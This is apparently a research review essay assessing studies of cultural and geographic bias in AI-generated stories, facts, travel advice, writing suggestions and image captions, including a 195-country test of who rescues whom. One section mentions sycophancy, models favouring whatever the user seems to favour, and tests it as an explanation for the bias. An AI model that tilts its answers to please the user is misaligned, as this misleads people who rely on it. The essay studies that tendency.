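Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the neutral stories underrepresent immigrants, who make up 1.8% in the stories and 14.3% of the US population. But the 1.8% is 210 out of the 11,830 neutral stories that mention another country. Out of all the neutral stories, the figure is 0.08%. Neither figure is comparable with the census, because a 100-word story about a doctor on a long shift has little reason to say where she was born, and she could be an immigrant without the reader knowing. Professional writers who tested models for *Fabula* (2026) provide more direct evidence of who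 the default character is. Several reported that characters they had deliberately left undescribed came out white, middle-class or Western, though these are the impressions of a small group.

These objections don't account for the differences between countries. Nothing required the models to make the patient foreign, and the word "American" can't explain why they wrote Kenyans and Haitians as patients but the French and Swedes as friends.

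### Helpers from 195 countries

Nguyen and colleagues anticipated part of the problem with their prompts, which is that language models tend to favour whatever the user seems to favour (sycophancy). A model might cast Americans as helpers simply because the prompt mentioned Americans. If so, a prompt about a Kenyan doctor should produce a Kenyan helping foreigners. To test this, the team rewrote the 50 power-laden prompts so that the dominant character came from each of 195 countries in turn ("a software developer from Canada who mentors a new employee"). GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, wrote 30 stories for each combination of prompt and country, for a total of 292,500.

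In only 172 of these did the model explicitly give another character a different nationality from the one in the prompt. All 172 of those characters were subordinate, which is uninformative because the prompts had already set the dominant character's nationality. The breakdown by country is more informative. Of the 1,500 stories with a helper from the United States, 21 (1.4%) had a foreign subordinate character, compared with 151 of 291,000 (0.05%) for the other 194 countries, which also had 1,500 stories each. An American helper was about 27 times as likely as a helper from elsewhere to have a foreigner to help.

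This is a much better comparison than the 61.5, because every prompt names the helper's country and only the country changes. The result is also very unlikely to be chance, since the other countries averaged fewer than one such story each. The Netherlands came second with six.

The United States has more immigrants than any other country, so an American mentor is more likely to meet a foreign recruit. This could be an innocent explanation, but most people in the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and helpers from there had at most six such stories. The wording could again have led the model to place Americans abroad. However, it rarely placed doctors from Kenya or Cuba abroad, even though Cuba is well known for sending doctors overseas.

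Nguyen and colleagues rightly conclude that sycophancy doesn't explain the pattern. If the model simply favoured the nationality in the prompt, all the countries should have done about as well as the United States. But ruling out sycophancy doesn't remove the effect of having labelled every dominant character in the older stories American, so it can't justify the ratio of 61.5.

The finding is also smaller than the headline suggests, since just over 1% of the American helpers in these stories helped anyone explicitly foreign. The true share could easily be higher, because the method misses patients described as "from Cairo" rather than "Egyptian". But 21 stories are too few to show which nationalities Americans usually rescue.

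It is unclear whether the older models were worse. Nguyen and colleagues compare the 1.4% with 1.8% in the earlier collection and infer that changing the model made little difference. But the 1.8% is the 8,919 subordinate characters divided by all 500,000 stories, half of which had no subordinate role to fill. Among the power-laden stories, the figure is 3.6%, more than twice the newer model's 1.4%. The newer model may be less likely to write such plots, or "a doctor from the United States" may suggest a foreign setting less strongly than "an American doctor" does.

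### Mango trees and final exams

Since explicit foreigners were so rare, the team also compared the wording of stories about Global Majority countries, meaning members of the Group of 77, with that of the rest. They scored each phrase in the two sets using TF-IDF, a standard measure that multiplies how often a phrase occurs by a weight that is higher for phrases found in fewer documents. The phrases whose scores differed most between the sets fell into five kinds.

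| Kind of phrase | Typical of Global Majority stories | Typical of the other stories |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "said softly", "patiently explained" | "offered help", "smiled proud" |
| Time | "new beginnings", "packed memories" | None |
| Body | "eyes sparkled", "squeezed hand" | None |
| Setting and work | "bustling market", "mango tree" | "coffee breaks", "brightest stars" |
| School | None | "star student", "final exam", "clear explanations" |

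Nguyen and colleagues read the Global Majority phrases as suggesting primitiveness and a lack of economic and educational progress. This reading is too strong for some of the phrases. Mango trees grow in Ghana and not in Norway, so mentioning them need not suggest primitiveness. "Patiently explained", a phrase typical of the Global Majority stories, describes a competent and kind person. In one example, Karim sells insurance in Kabul's marketplace, where it "was a foreign concept to many". Few Afghans have insurance, and Karim is a professional who is good at his job.

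Climate and income don't account for the difference in school phrases. Every country had the same 15 prompts about a star student who helps a struggling one, so exams were equally relevant to stories set in Accra and in Toronto. Exams are at least as important to pupils in Ghana or India as in Canada. Yet no phrase about school was among those typical of the Global Majority stories. The measure only shows which phrases differ most, not how common they are, so many stories set in Ghana may still mention exams.

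The team sorted the phrases into categories after seeing them and settled disagreements among themselves. The members work in the United States, though all are immigrants from the Global Majority or descend from such families. People living in the places the stories depict might read them differently. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) recruited 108 annotators from 71 regions of India to mark misrepresentations in stories about India. A similar panel of Kenyans or Guatemalans could identify the rescue plots they object to.

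Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They tested only English prompts and models from US companies, and they used only one model in the 195-country study. They left out religion, and their list of countries excludes territories, stateless peoples and Indigenous nations.

### What newer stories add

The models in the original collection date from 2023, and GPT-4.1 Nano was a budget model even at release. Later studies cover more recent models but address different questions.

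Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, had five models write stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. A classifier could tell almost perfectly which nationality a GPT-4o Mini story was for. When the team removed the 11% of words most closely tied to particular nationalities, the classifier did no better than guessing. Most of the remaining text looked like a shared plot into which the models had put different names, foods and sports. The phrase "became a role model", for example, followed a local name in stories for 192 of the 193 nationalities.

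*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) also criticises this sameness, based on 11,800 GPT-4o-mini stories for 236 countries. For roles, though, the sameness is fairly good news, because when the prompt makes a Haitian child the hero, the models seem to let the child act and succeed much as an American child would. The subordinate roles appear when a story needs somebody to help and the prompt doesn't say who. Bhatt and colleagues still found a difference in the local details. For 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, the stereotyped words in the stories were offensive on average, according to ratings from an existing collection of stereotypes.

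Generated stories also depict more hardship in poor countries than in rich ones. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) analysed more than 300,000 stories and travel recommendations from five models and found 60% fewer stories of hardship about high-income countries than about low-income ones. Hardship is more common in poor countries, so some gap is justified, but there is no agreed baseline for its size.

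Le Jeune and colleagues tested 23 models in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. According to their online table of associations, 14 of the models disproportionately gave main characters from South or Central America only a basic education. But in six models, main characters who worked in healthcare came from sub-Saharan Africa 3.4 times as often as main characters in general. British raters counted this association as a harmful stereotype too, but it reverses the rescue plot, since the African character gives the care. It also makes the complete absence of Africans from the dominant roles in 2023 look even more like a result of the word "American".

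None of these studies recorded who helps whom. One automated approach is to count words for agency, such as those about achieving or deciding. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) did this for 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, with families from 35 countries. Stories for sons used such words 8.5% more often than stories for daughters, and used words about warmth and belonging 6.7% less often. The team compared sons with daughters in the same setting, not one country with another. Comparing countries this way wouldn't detect rescue plots either, because the method counts words across the whole story. The story about Guatemala would score high on agency because of Elizabeth Osborne's decisions, even though no other character has any agency.

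### Asylum interviews and aid appeals

Generated texts that affect what happens to real people matter more than made-up stories about doctors. In October 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it had completed a pilot in which immigration officers practised interviews with refugees played by generative AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite the pilot as a main reason for their study, although they did not test the system. If simulated Hondurans were usually helpless and poor, an officer might come to expect this of real applicants, and might doubt a confident Honduran lawyer who had fled because of her work. Such portrayals could plausibly lead to a denial of asylum, but there is no evidence yet that this has happened.

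Some evidence suggests that AI conversations about refugees can change what people support. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) had participants in Britain and Kenya talk with a chatbot in one of several ways. The most effective was a role-play that put participants into a first-person story to encourage them to take a refugee's perspective. Compared with a chat about everyday life, it raised support for refugees by 9.7 percentage points in Britain and 12.6 in Kenya. Effects in a British follow-up two weeks later were weaker and not statistically significant.

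The same role-play had no significant effect on how participants perceived refugees, for instance as a threat. The estimates were positive in both countries (3.9 and 4.6 points), so a small improvement is possible. Still, the results suggest that people can become more willing to help a group without thinking noticeably better of it. That might satisfy a charity, but not someone who objects that rescue plots teach readers to see others as people to help and not as equals. The experiment did not include a story told from the helper's side, so it can't show whether one would do more harm or raise more support.

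Research on fundraising mostly measures persuasion. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that language models outperformed people at writing donation appeals. An appeal may raise more money because it shows a helpless child waiting for a foreigner, and a test that measures only donations would count this as a success. Developers and charities would need to check how the most successful appeals portray recipients before using them widely.

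*Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a related worry among volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, local groups that organise relief during the war. One participant was particularly concerned that AI-written reports would not reflect what was happening on the ground, and in another case a donor questioned whether AI had written an entire proposal. Because these volunteers are Sudanese people rescuing other Sudanese people, a report that followed the usual plot of local victims and foreign helpers would misdescribe their work to the donors who fund it.

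## Missing knowledge and missing points of view

An AI-written report on relief work in Sudan could also mislead donors by leaving something out. The model might have no information about a particular district of Khartoum. It might also omit things it could describe if asked. For example, it might write only about foreign agencies, and mention the communal kitchens run by Sudanese volunteers only when a user asks about local groups. Or, when a user asks what Sudan needs, it might never mention the argument that foreign aid can prolong a war.

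### Facts about poorer countries

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for World Bank statistics on about 200 countries. The 11 statistics included population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person, which made 2,225 questions for each model. They scored every answer by its relative error:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's number and b is the World Bank's. If the World Bank's unemployment figure is 8% and the model's answer is 6%, the error is 2 / 8 = 0.25. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It rose steadily as country income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest error of any region in 15 of the 20 models.

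Some of this gap comes from the questions. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can correctly answer 100% for Denmark without knowing anything specific about it, but it has to know the figure for Chad. Relative error also penalizes small absolute errors heavily when the true value is small. A model that answers 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person when the truth is 0.1 gets the same score as one that answers 7 tonnes when the truth is 14, and emissions were among the statistics with the largest regional gaps.

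One result suggests that web search could reduce these errors. When Cohere's Command model could search the web before answering, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between income groups shrank from 0.15 to 0.02. Many chatbots now search the web, so the 2023 figures probably overstate the problem for their users.

In *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) tested models on an easier kind of fact. They gave models the name of a capital or a city with more than 100,000 people and asked which country it was in. Their conclusion that models' knowledge is weakest for Africa holds for older models such as BERT, which fill in blanks and can't chat, but the results for the five newer models are mixed.

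| Model | Capitals in Europe | Capitals in Africa | Large cities in Europe | Large cities in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 94% | 83% | 71% | 69% |
| Llama 3 | 90% | 89% | 71% | 71% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 54% | 56% | 58% | 55% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 60% | 67% | 61% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 91% | 71% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 was clearly better on Africa than on Europe. Shared place names may explain part of this, since a model can confuse Athens in Greece with Athens in Georgia but is unlikely to confuse Ouagadougou with another city.

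Decoupes and colleagues worry that poor geographical knowledge will hamper disaster relief in the countries that need it most, though the evidence they examine doesn't show this yet. Models that sorted disaster tweets into categories such as damage and rescue did better on earthquakes in Ecuador and Mexico than on most hurricanes in the United States, apparently because the kind of disaster mattered more than the place.

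The models in both studies are several generations old. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers should study AI training, says the field still lacks a systematic way to measure which cultures models distort or leave out, or to predict this before release.

### Who appears when nobody asks

A model that can correctly place Lagos in Nigeria may still never recommend visiting it. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, using two Google models that are now old, PaLM and PaLM 2. They gave PaLM 2 seven requests of the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and collected 280 answers. Cities in Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the answers, and cities in Western Europe and East Asia in 41% each. No answer named a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa, the Caribbean, Central Asia or the Pacific islands.

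Colonial history can't be the whole explanation, because Australia and New Zealand appeared in only 3% of answers, the same as North Africa. London was the only Northern European city named. The model seems to have named the most famous places, which is a natural response to a request for one city. But fame depends partly on who wrote the guidebooks. The reasons for naming a place also differed. South Asia came up mostly when the user wanted a spiritual journey, and the usual answer was Varanasi.

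In their other test, PaLM wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and raters in India marked the themes. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were in Europe or the Americas, and nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least often were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African cities mentioned the economy more often than those of other cities, but they mentioned culture (21%) about as often as the economy (20%).

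*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that they rarely specify what a better output would have been. Liu, Goel and colleagues had to infer that Qadri and colleagues wanted equal amounts of cultural information about every place. Equal coverage is reasonable for descriptions, since every large city has buildings, music and food worth mentioning. It makes less sense for travel advice, where a fair baseline might be visitor numbers, the quality of the museums or what the user has already seen.

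A model's default output can also hide gaps in its knowledge. In the talk *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Zuckerman (2025) describes a Kashmiri colleague who asks ChatGPT for opening lines to stories. ChatGPT does well when the story is about a young man in London or Paris. For Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, it gives generic details of a poor country, which would convince an American but not a Kashmiri. A statement that ChatGPT had little information about Srinagar would have been more useful to both.

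### Theories that models know but do not use

A Kashmiri can spot a generic portrayal of Srinagar, but an omitted theory is harder to notice because every sentence in the answer may be true and the answer may look complete. Only readers who already know the theory, and so need the answer least, will notice the omission.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, meaning wrongs done to people as knowers, helps to explain why this might matter. One kind, testimonial injustice, occurs when a listener gives someone less credibility because of prejudice. Another, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it. Before the 1970s, for example, women had no common term for sexual harassment, so they found it hard to complain about it or even to see it as a single problem.

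*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies both ideas to language models, and counts it as testimonial injustice when a model mistranslates or fails to recognise contributions in less dominant languages. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) focuses more on the people who receive the answers. It argues that speakers of smaller languages suffer an injustice of access when a model gives them different information because its developers neglected their language.

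Fricker's concept fits omitted theories imperfectly. If a theory has been in print for fifty years and a model can explain it, the shared stock of concepts already includes it. But if a student in Nairobi asks a model why her country is poor, learns only about weak institutions and poor roads, and has no other source, she is in a similar position to the women before the 1970s. How serious the wrong is therefore also depends on her teachers and library.

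### 112 prompts from South Africa

Sioux McKenna and Nompilo Tshuma, who study higher education in South Africa, looked for such omissions in *Insidious by Design*. Between September 2025 and February 2026 they sent 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, nearly always using the free versions. In 96 of the prompts, they asked for a story about someone with one of 12 names who either "got out of bed" or was collecting a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification. In the other 16, they asked each model the same four questions about development.

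Characters with Black African names tended to live in or near townships, the segregated settlements of the apartheid era, with little money and a family that had made sacrifices for them. ChatGPT's Mthokozisi, for example, carries a notebook of business ideas and half-written poems and whispers encouragement to himself in isiZulu. Characters with Afrikaner names had plans, such as the timetable ChatGPT gave Schalk, which runs from that night's family party to joining the engineering society in February.

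These examples are weaker than they look. Mthokozisi straightens his sheets in his story, so it evidently comes from the prompt about getting out of bed. Schalk's timetable comes from the prompt about the certificate, according to McKenna and Tshuma's article in Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, and anyone who has just passed their final exams has reason to plan the coming year. Another comparison, between Grok's Schalk and its Nompilo, whose story describes her feelings but no career plans, changes the character's sex as well as race. McKenna and Tshuma report that the contrast held across the stories, but they give no counts to support this. Their article also says that the only university the models named was Cape Town, although the paper quotes a story in which Schalk is going to Stellenbosch.

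They asked what the difference was between the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds. The four answers compared incomes, infrastructure, life expectancy and literacy. ChatGPT called "underdeveloped" a problematic term and then kept using it. None of the answers mentioned the theory that colonial extraction caused the colonies' poverty, which the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney set out in *How Europe Underdeveloped Africa* (1972). None named the Egyptian economist Samir Amin or Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who wrote about colonial rule in Algeria.

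When asked how aid organisations should work in Africa, all four models recommended local ownership and building local skills. None of their answers discussed whether the aid system could achieve development at all. The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, whose *Dead Aid* (2009) argues that it can't, appeared in one of the 16 answers, where Claude mentioned her only to note that people disagree about aid. The answers about what developing countries need recommended better governance, infrastructure and technology, and none discussed Ujamaa, the Tanzanian president Julius Nyerere's socialism based on village cooperation.

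The 112 prompts produced only one answer per question from each model, but a chatbot's answers vary between runs, as *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) notes. If every model mentioned Rodney's theory in a fifth of its answers about the "underdeveloped" world, four answers would all omit it 41% of the time (0.8⁴), while sixteen would all omit it only 3% of the time.

McKenna and Tshuma also judged the answers themselves, knowing which name or model each came from, and they describe the results as suggestive rather than definitive. More seriously, they didn't compare the answers with other short introductions. A chatbot giving a general answer may cite nobody, and the paper doesn't report whether the answers named any Western economists. If they named several and no Africans, that would support the complaint. A comparison might well support it too, since many textbooks on development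 cover dependency theory, the school to which Amin belonged and to which Rodney was close.

Including both Rodney and Moyo would also show how varied the missing ideas are. Rodney was a Marxist, while Moyo wants private finance and trade to replace aid. A student who read both would learn that critics of the development industry disagree about much else, which is more useful than a single "African perspective" added at the end.

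Even an answer that named every recorded point of view would leave people out. In "Can the Subaltern Speak?" (1988), the Indian literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak asked whether the subaltern, the colonised people with the least power, could be heard. Her main example is the burning of widows in British India. British officials said they were rescuing the women, and some Indian men said the women wanted to die, but the records preserve almost nothing of what the women thought. Spivak answers no, in the sense that people with power don't hear what a subaltern woman says as her own view.

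Rodney, Amin and Moyo all had doctorates and published in European languages. A farmer in Malawi who thinks an aid agency's seeds are useless is missing from both their books and the World Bank's reports. A model could easily write a moving monologue for her, but its content would be a guess, and a convincing guess could make her absence harder to notice.

### Whether an idea that appears on request has been erased

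McKenna and Tshuma acknowledge that models can write about African thinkers when a user asks, so Rodney's theory is still in the model. It could nonetheless count as erased under the definition given by Liu and colleagues. They define erasure as giving something less emphasis than it would have in a better alternative, where "better" means doing less to repeat an unjust pattern. Anyone who claims erasure has to specify six things, which for Rodney might be as follows.

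| Part of the definition | Rodney's theory |
|---|---|
| Target | The claim that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment |
| Object of analysis | A chatbot's answer about the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds |
| Background conditions | A long habit of using African scholars as suppliers of data for theories made in Europe and North America |
| Base knowledge | The published literature on development, which users expect a general-purpose chatbot to draw on |
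| Alternative | An answer that also explains the claim in a sentence or two |
| De-emphasis | The claim is absent, or shrinks to a passing mention of colonialism |

This definition only compares two answers, so a model can erase an idea that it would explain if asked. Calling this erasure seems right for the question about the "underdeveloped" world, since Rodney's book is about how it came to be underdeveloped. It's less convincing for the question about aid organisations, where the user may just want practical advice.

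The definition also limits the objection that McKenna and Tshuma collected too few answers. Liu and colleagues argue that a single output can meet the definition, such as a news summary saying that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" when police officers had shot him. A single answer can likewise leave out a theory it should have included. But McKenna and Tshuma claim that models do this systematically, and showing that requires many answers.

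Every short answer leaves out most of what people have thought about its subject, so the hard part is deciding what the answer should say instead. Liu and colleagues give the example of asking a model what gives life to the body. A purely Western medical answer ignores other traditions, but it is unclear how many of them a good answer should include, or in what order.

A student who has never heard of Rodney can't ask for him by name, but she can ask what critics of the first answer would say. McKenna and Tshuma didn't try this. If that question reliably produced Rodney's theory, the omission would do little harm to users who ask it, but it would still affect those who copy the first answer into an essay.

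### What happened to essays from India

Writing suggestions bring a model's defaults into people's own texts more directly, because the user doesn't have to ask a question. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The study randomly assigned 65 of them to see suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

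GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, and Americans accepted 19%. Accepted suggestions made up about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

The team used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A second program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contain no food or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%.

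These results are good evidence that suggestions make people's writing more alike, but much weaker evidence that Indians' writing moved towards Americans'. The two groups' texts became more similar by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions, and by 0.12 when only the Americans had them. Both effects are small, and Agarwal and colleagues report no test of the difference between them. The Indians also used more of the model's text, so their writing would have moved further even if the model's style were halfway between the two countries' styles. The significance tests make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

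The content of the essays also changed. Writing about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, an Indian participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. One with suggestions described sweets, new clothes, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could apply to almost any festival. But the team analysed only the Indian essays this way, so American essays about Thanksgiving may have lost just as much detail. Indians with suggestions also finished about 35% faster, and some of the vagueness may come from writing in a hurry.

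It is unclear whether the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Indian public figures were the subject of 13 of the 24 Indian essays written without suggestions and 16 of the 36 written with them. This difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o had no information about where the writer lived, and in the team's early trials it gave Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian. A product that used the writer's location might do better, but it could also introduce clichés.

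### Whether models will narrow future writing

If people publish such essays online, developers may collect them and train the next models on them. Zuckerman, who has spent two decades promoting blogs from the Global South, bases a warning on this possibility. He borrows from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist who argued in prison under Mussolini that schools, newspapers and churches keep an unjust order in place by making it seem like common sense. Zuckerman's argument has four steps:

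1. Models absorb the values of the people who wrote most of the digitised text, who are mainly Western, educated and rich.
2. People use models to produce large amounts of new text with the same values.
3. Developers train later models on that text.
4. So those values become harder to dislodge with each generation.

Moderation could have a similar effect. Zuckerman notes that Meta detects hate speech with a model that works better in languages with a lot of online text. If the model removes harmless posts in Burmese, those posts can't be used to train a better Burmese model.

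How far the narrowing would go depends on whether people change how they write. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of what people write about African poverty mentions Rodney's theory, that models mention it a fifth as often as their training text does, and that half of all new text comes from models. If people keep writing as before, the share in new text falls to 6% in the first round (half of 10% plus half of 2%) and settles at about 5.6%. If people start to write like the text around them, it falls to 6%, then 3.6%, then 2.2%, and continues towards zero. Developers can change the outcome by filtering out generated text or giving more weight to older sources.

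Zuckerman argues that the loop exists but doesn't measure it. The Indian essays are evidence for one part of it, since people's texts became more alike while they used the suggestions, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone wrote differently afterwards. Machine-learning researchers have produced an extreme version of the loop, called model collapse, by repeatedly training models on their own output. Commercial developers also train on a great deal of human text, so those experiments don't show what will happen to Rodney's work.

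The claim that a model's values are hard to change is also open to doubt. Zuckerman's main example is Elon Musk, whose company has had to give its chatbot Grok explicit instructions to make it agree with him. Zuckerman cites a study in which Grok and four other models gave nearly the same verdicts on disputed statements. But some of those statements were about the age of the earth and the cause of climate change, on which models may agree because the evidence is strong. Post-training can shift at least some preferences, as *It's the humans, not the data* found for models' views of China.

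Models could instead bring neglected traditions to more readers. A student whose school has no library can ask a model to summarize Amin's economics, translate a passage from French and explain how his opponents replied. Until recently she would have needed a university for this. The benefit is greatest for people who speak a language the models handle well, and it depends on knowing what to ask for.

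Communities can also build tools for their own archives. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, had about thirty years of recorded speech that nobody could search. Zuckerman describes how 2,500 people recorded 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, partly through a contest between canoe-racing teams. These recordings were used to train a program that now transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. The broadcaster's archive is probably too small to train a large language model with current methods, but people can now search it, and learners can check their pronunciation against recordings of elders.

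Te Hiku controls its own data and chose its own purpose, so its success is weak evidence of how ChatGPT affects Rodney's readership. To test that more directly, researchers could give some students a chatbot and others a search engine or a textbook, ask them all to write essays on why some countries are poor, and count the theories they use. They could repeat the exercise a month later without the tools to see which theories the students still used.

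## The idea of a gaze built into a model

Some researchers think the rankings, rescue plots and missing theories share a gaze, a standpoint built into a depiction from which some people look and judge while others are on display. These faults may also be separate and have separate causes. In the invented story about Chanda, for example, the model mentions that her road is dusty. A teacher who walks that road every morning would hardly remark on the dust, so the detail seems to reflect a visitor's view.

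### From Hollywood to Martinique

The term became well known through film theory. Mulvey (1975), in *Visual Pleasure and Narrative Cinema*, argued that men in classic Hollywood films do the looking and drive the plot, while women are there for men to look at. The camera shows the heroine as the hero sees her, and spectators come to share his view because they identify with him as the one who makes things happen. Mulvey used Freud's theories, including the fear of castration, to explain why spectators find this pleasurable. The critic Camille Paglia called the argument "simplistic", according to ScreenHub's *Half a century of the ‘male gaze’*.

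Mulvey's idea can apply to language models because she places the gaze in the film, not in a particular viewer. A woman in the audience sees the heroine from the same angle as the man beside her, whatever she thinks of it. So a program without eyes or desires could write a story that has a gaze in this sense.

The American writer bell hooks objected that film theorists wrote about "women" as if all women were white. In *Black Looks*, hooks (1992) reports that most of the Black women she talked to had resisted identifying with what they saw on screen, because Hollywood either left them out or mocked them. She calls this critical way of watching an "oppositional gaze". She also notes that slave-owners punished enslaved people for looking, which made the right to look part of the hierarchy. She cares more about the standpoint an image comes from than whether the image is good or bad. Someone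 who makes a sympathetic portrait without examining that standpoint may still recreate what she calls the imperial gaze, "the look that seeks to dominate, subjugate, and colonize".

hooks draws on Frantz Fanon, who described what it was like to be the person on display. Fanon (1952), in *The Fact of Blackness*, recalls a white child in France who saw him and told its mother that it was frightened. The child knew nothing about him. It was afraid of a figure that white people had "woven" out of "a thousand details, anecdotes, stories". Compliments didn't help, because when people told him that their Senegalese history teacher was quite bright, they implied that this was surprising. Macey, in *Fanon, phenomenology, race*, points out that the chapter's English title is a mistranslation. It should be "The Lived Experience of the Black Man", since Fanon denies that blackness is a fact. Fanon's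 gaze therefore needs somebody who feels it, which Mulvey's doesn't. But a thousand details, anecdotes and stories is a fair description of what a language model learns from.

### The silicon gaze and the colonial gaze

In their audit of 20.3 million forced choices between places, Kerche and colleagues introduced the term "silicon gaze" for how AI systems "see and render geographies", modelling the idea on Mulvey's male gaze. They argue that this gaze is shaped by the social positions and unequal power behind the training data, the designers and the platform's owners. Before the internet, they note, scientific societies and surveying offices in imperial capitals decided which places appeared on maps and under what names, and those decisions carry over into today's data. They suggest that users who get an answer about a place ask who is missing from it, which measurable thing has replaced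 the quality they asked about, and whether the text reads like a cliché.

Alenichev and colleagues use "colonial gaze" more narrowly, to mean the viewpoint from which colonisers demeaned, exaggerated and erased the people they ruled. An AI system reproduces this gaze when it identifies the people and objects in an image, and describes how they are related, as colonisers would have.

Kerche and his co-authors define the silicon gaze by where it comes from, while Alenichev and his co-authors define the colonial gaze by its content. A Chinese company's model would also have a silicon gaze, though Kerche and his co-authors concede in a note that its biases would differ. The model would have a colonial gaze only if it described colonised people as the colonisers did. The silicon gaze also covers judgments about rich places, such as which New York neighbourhood has the most beautiful people. The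 colonial gaze is easier to test because researchers can compare a model's output with the colonisers' recorded descriptions.

### One hundred photographs of human zoos

From the 1870s to the 1930s, exhibitors in Europe and the United States put colonised people on show in zoos, parks and world's fairs. They kidnapped some of these people, and some died during the tours. Millions of visitors came to see supposedly primitive people in mock villages. Historians now call these events human zoos.

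In July 2024, Alenichev and colleagues gave 100 photographs of human zoos to Midjourney v6, an image generator that can also describe pictures. They chose photographs that were common online because these were probably in the model's training data. Sixty showed people from Africa. The team had started with 134 photographs, but Midjourney's filters rejected 34. They collected 20 captions for each of the remaining 100 and coded these 2,000 captions for five kinds of harm. They then generated more captions for close reading, which brought the total to 3,839.

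| Code | What it means | Instances | Share of 2,000 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Mislabels or leaves out a people's identity, practices or suffering | 1,090 | 54.5% | Kanak women from New Caledonia become an "African family" |
| Essentialism | Reduces varied cultures to a few generic traits | 832 | 41.6% | People wear loincloths that aren't in the photograph |
| Othering | Makes people exotic, mysterious, violent or primitive | 568 | 28.4% | A "mystic village" |
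| Infantilisation | Treats adults as children, or as simple, cheerful and compliant | 535 | 26.8% | Congolese people aged 18 to 31 become "children" and their kidnapper a "teacher" |
| Dehumanisation | Turns people into animals or objects | 221 | 11.1% | People become mannequins |

The percentages are instances divided by captions, so they are shares of captions only if the team counted each code at most once per caption. If they did, at least 66% of the captions had a code. Three or more codes appeared in 202 captions. Even if all 202 had all five codes, the remaining 2,236 instances would need at least 1,118 more captions, because each of those could have at most two codes.

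Some of the codes are very broad. The list of essentialist terms includes "African" and "traditional", and describing people as smiling or posing counts as a sign of infantilisation, though many captions of French wedding photographs would also mention smiles. One researcher did all the coding, and the team acknowledges that othering and infantilisation are especially subjective. Other captions are hard to defend under any coding scheme. For example, Midjourney presented a photograph of white visitors feeding a Congolese girl over a fence at the 1958 world's fair in Brussels as a scene of inclusivity.

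### What the captioner could have seen

The exhibitors staged these scenes to look real. In Turin in 1911, they made kidnapped Somalis stand around a mock village as if at home, and the guidebooks stressed how authentic it was. Someone who found the photograph without a label would probably describe it as a Somali village. The study codes phrases such as "people in their huts" as cultural erasure, but a captioner with no colonial viewpoint would make the same mistake. The mistake still matters, because a museum that used the software to catalogue its archive would repeat the exhibitors' deception to its visitors.

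Staging doesn't explain why Midjourney described loincloths that weren't in the photographs, or why it used the word "savages", which doesn't describe anything a camera can record. These most likely came from its training data. However, 17 of the photographs had their original captions printed on them. One of the closest matches between Midjourney's wording and the colonial wording is for a photograph of people from Cape Lopez, in what is now Gabon. This is also the photograph for which Midjourney appeared to respond to the printed caption, so its wording may have come from that caption.

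The main weakness is that the team captioned only human zoos. Three comparisons would help to separate the possible causes.

| Photographs to add | What it would mean if the codes were about as common |
|---|---|
| The German village at the 1893 Chicago fair, which also had a village of people from Dahomey | The model repeats the staging, whoever is on show |
| Portraits by African studio photographers | The model is responding to the people, not the exhibition |
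| The same 100 photographs with a sentence about the coercion | The colonial wording persists even when the model has the context |

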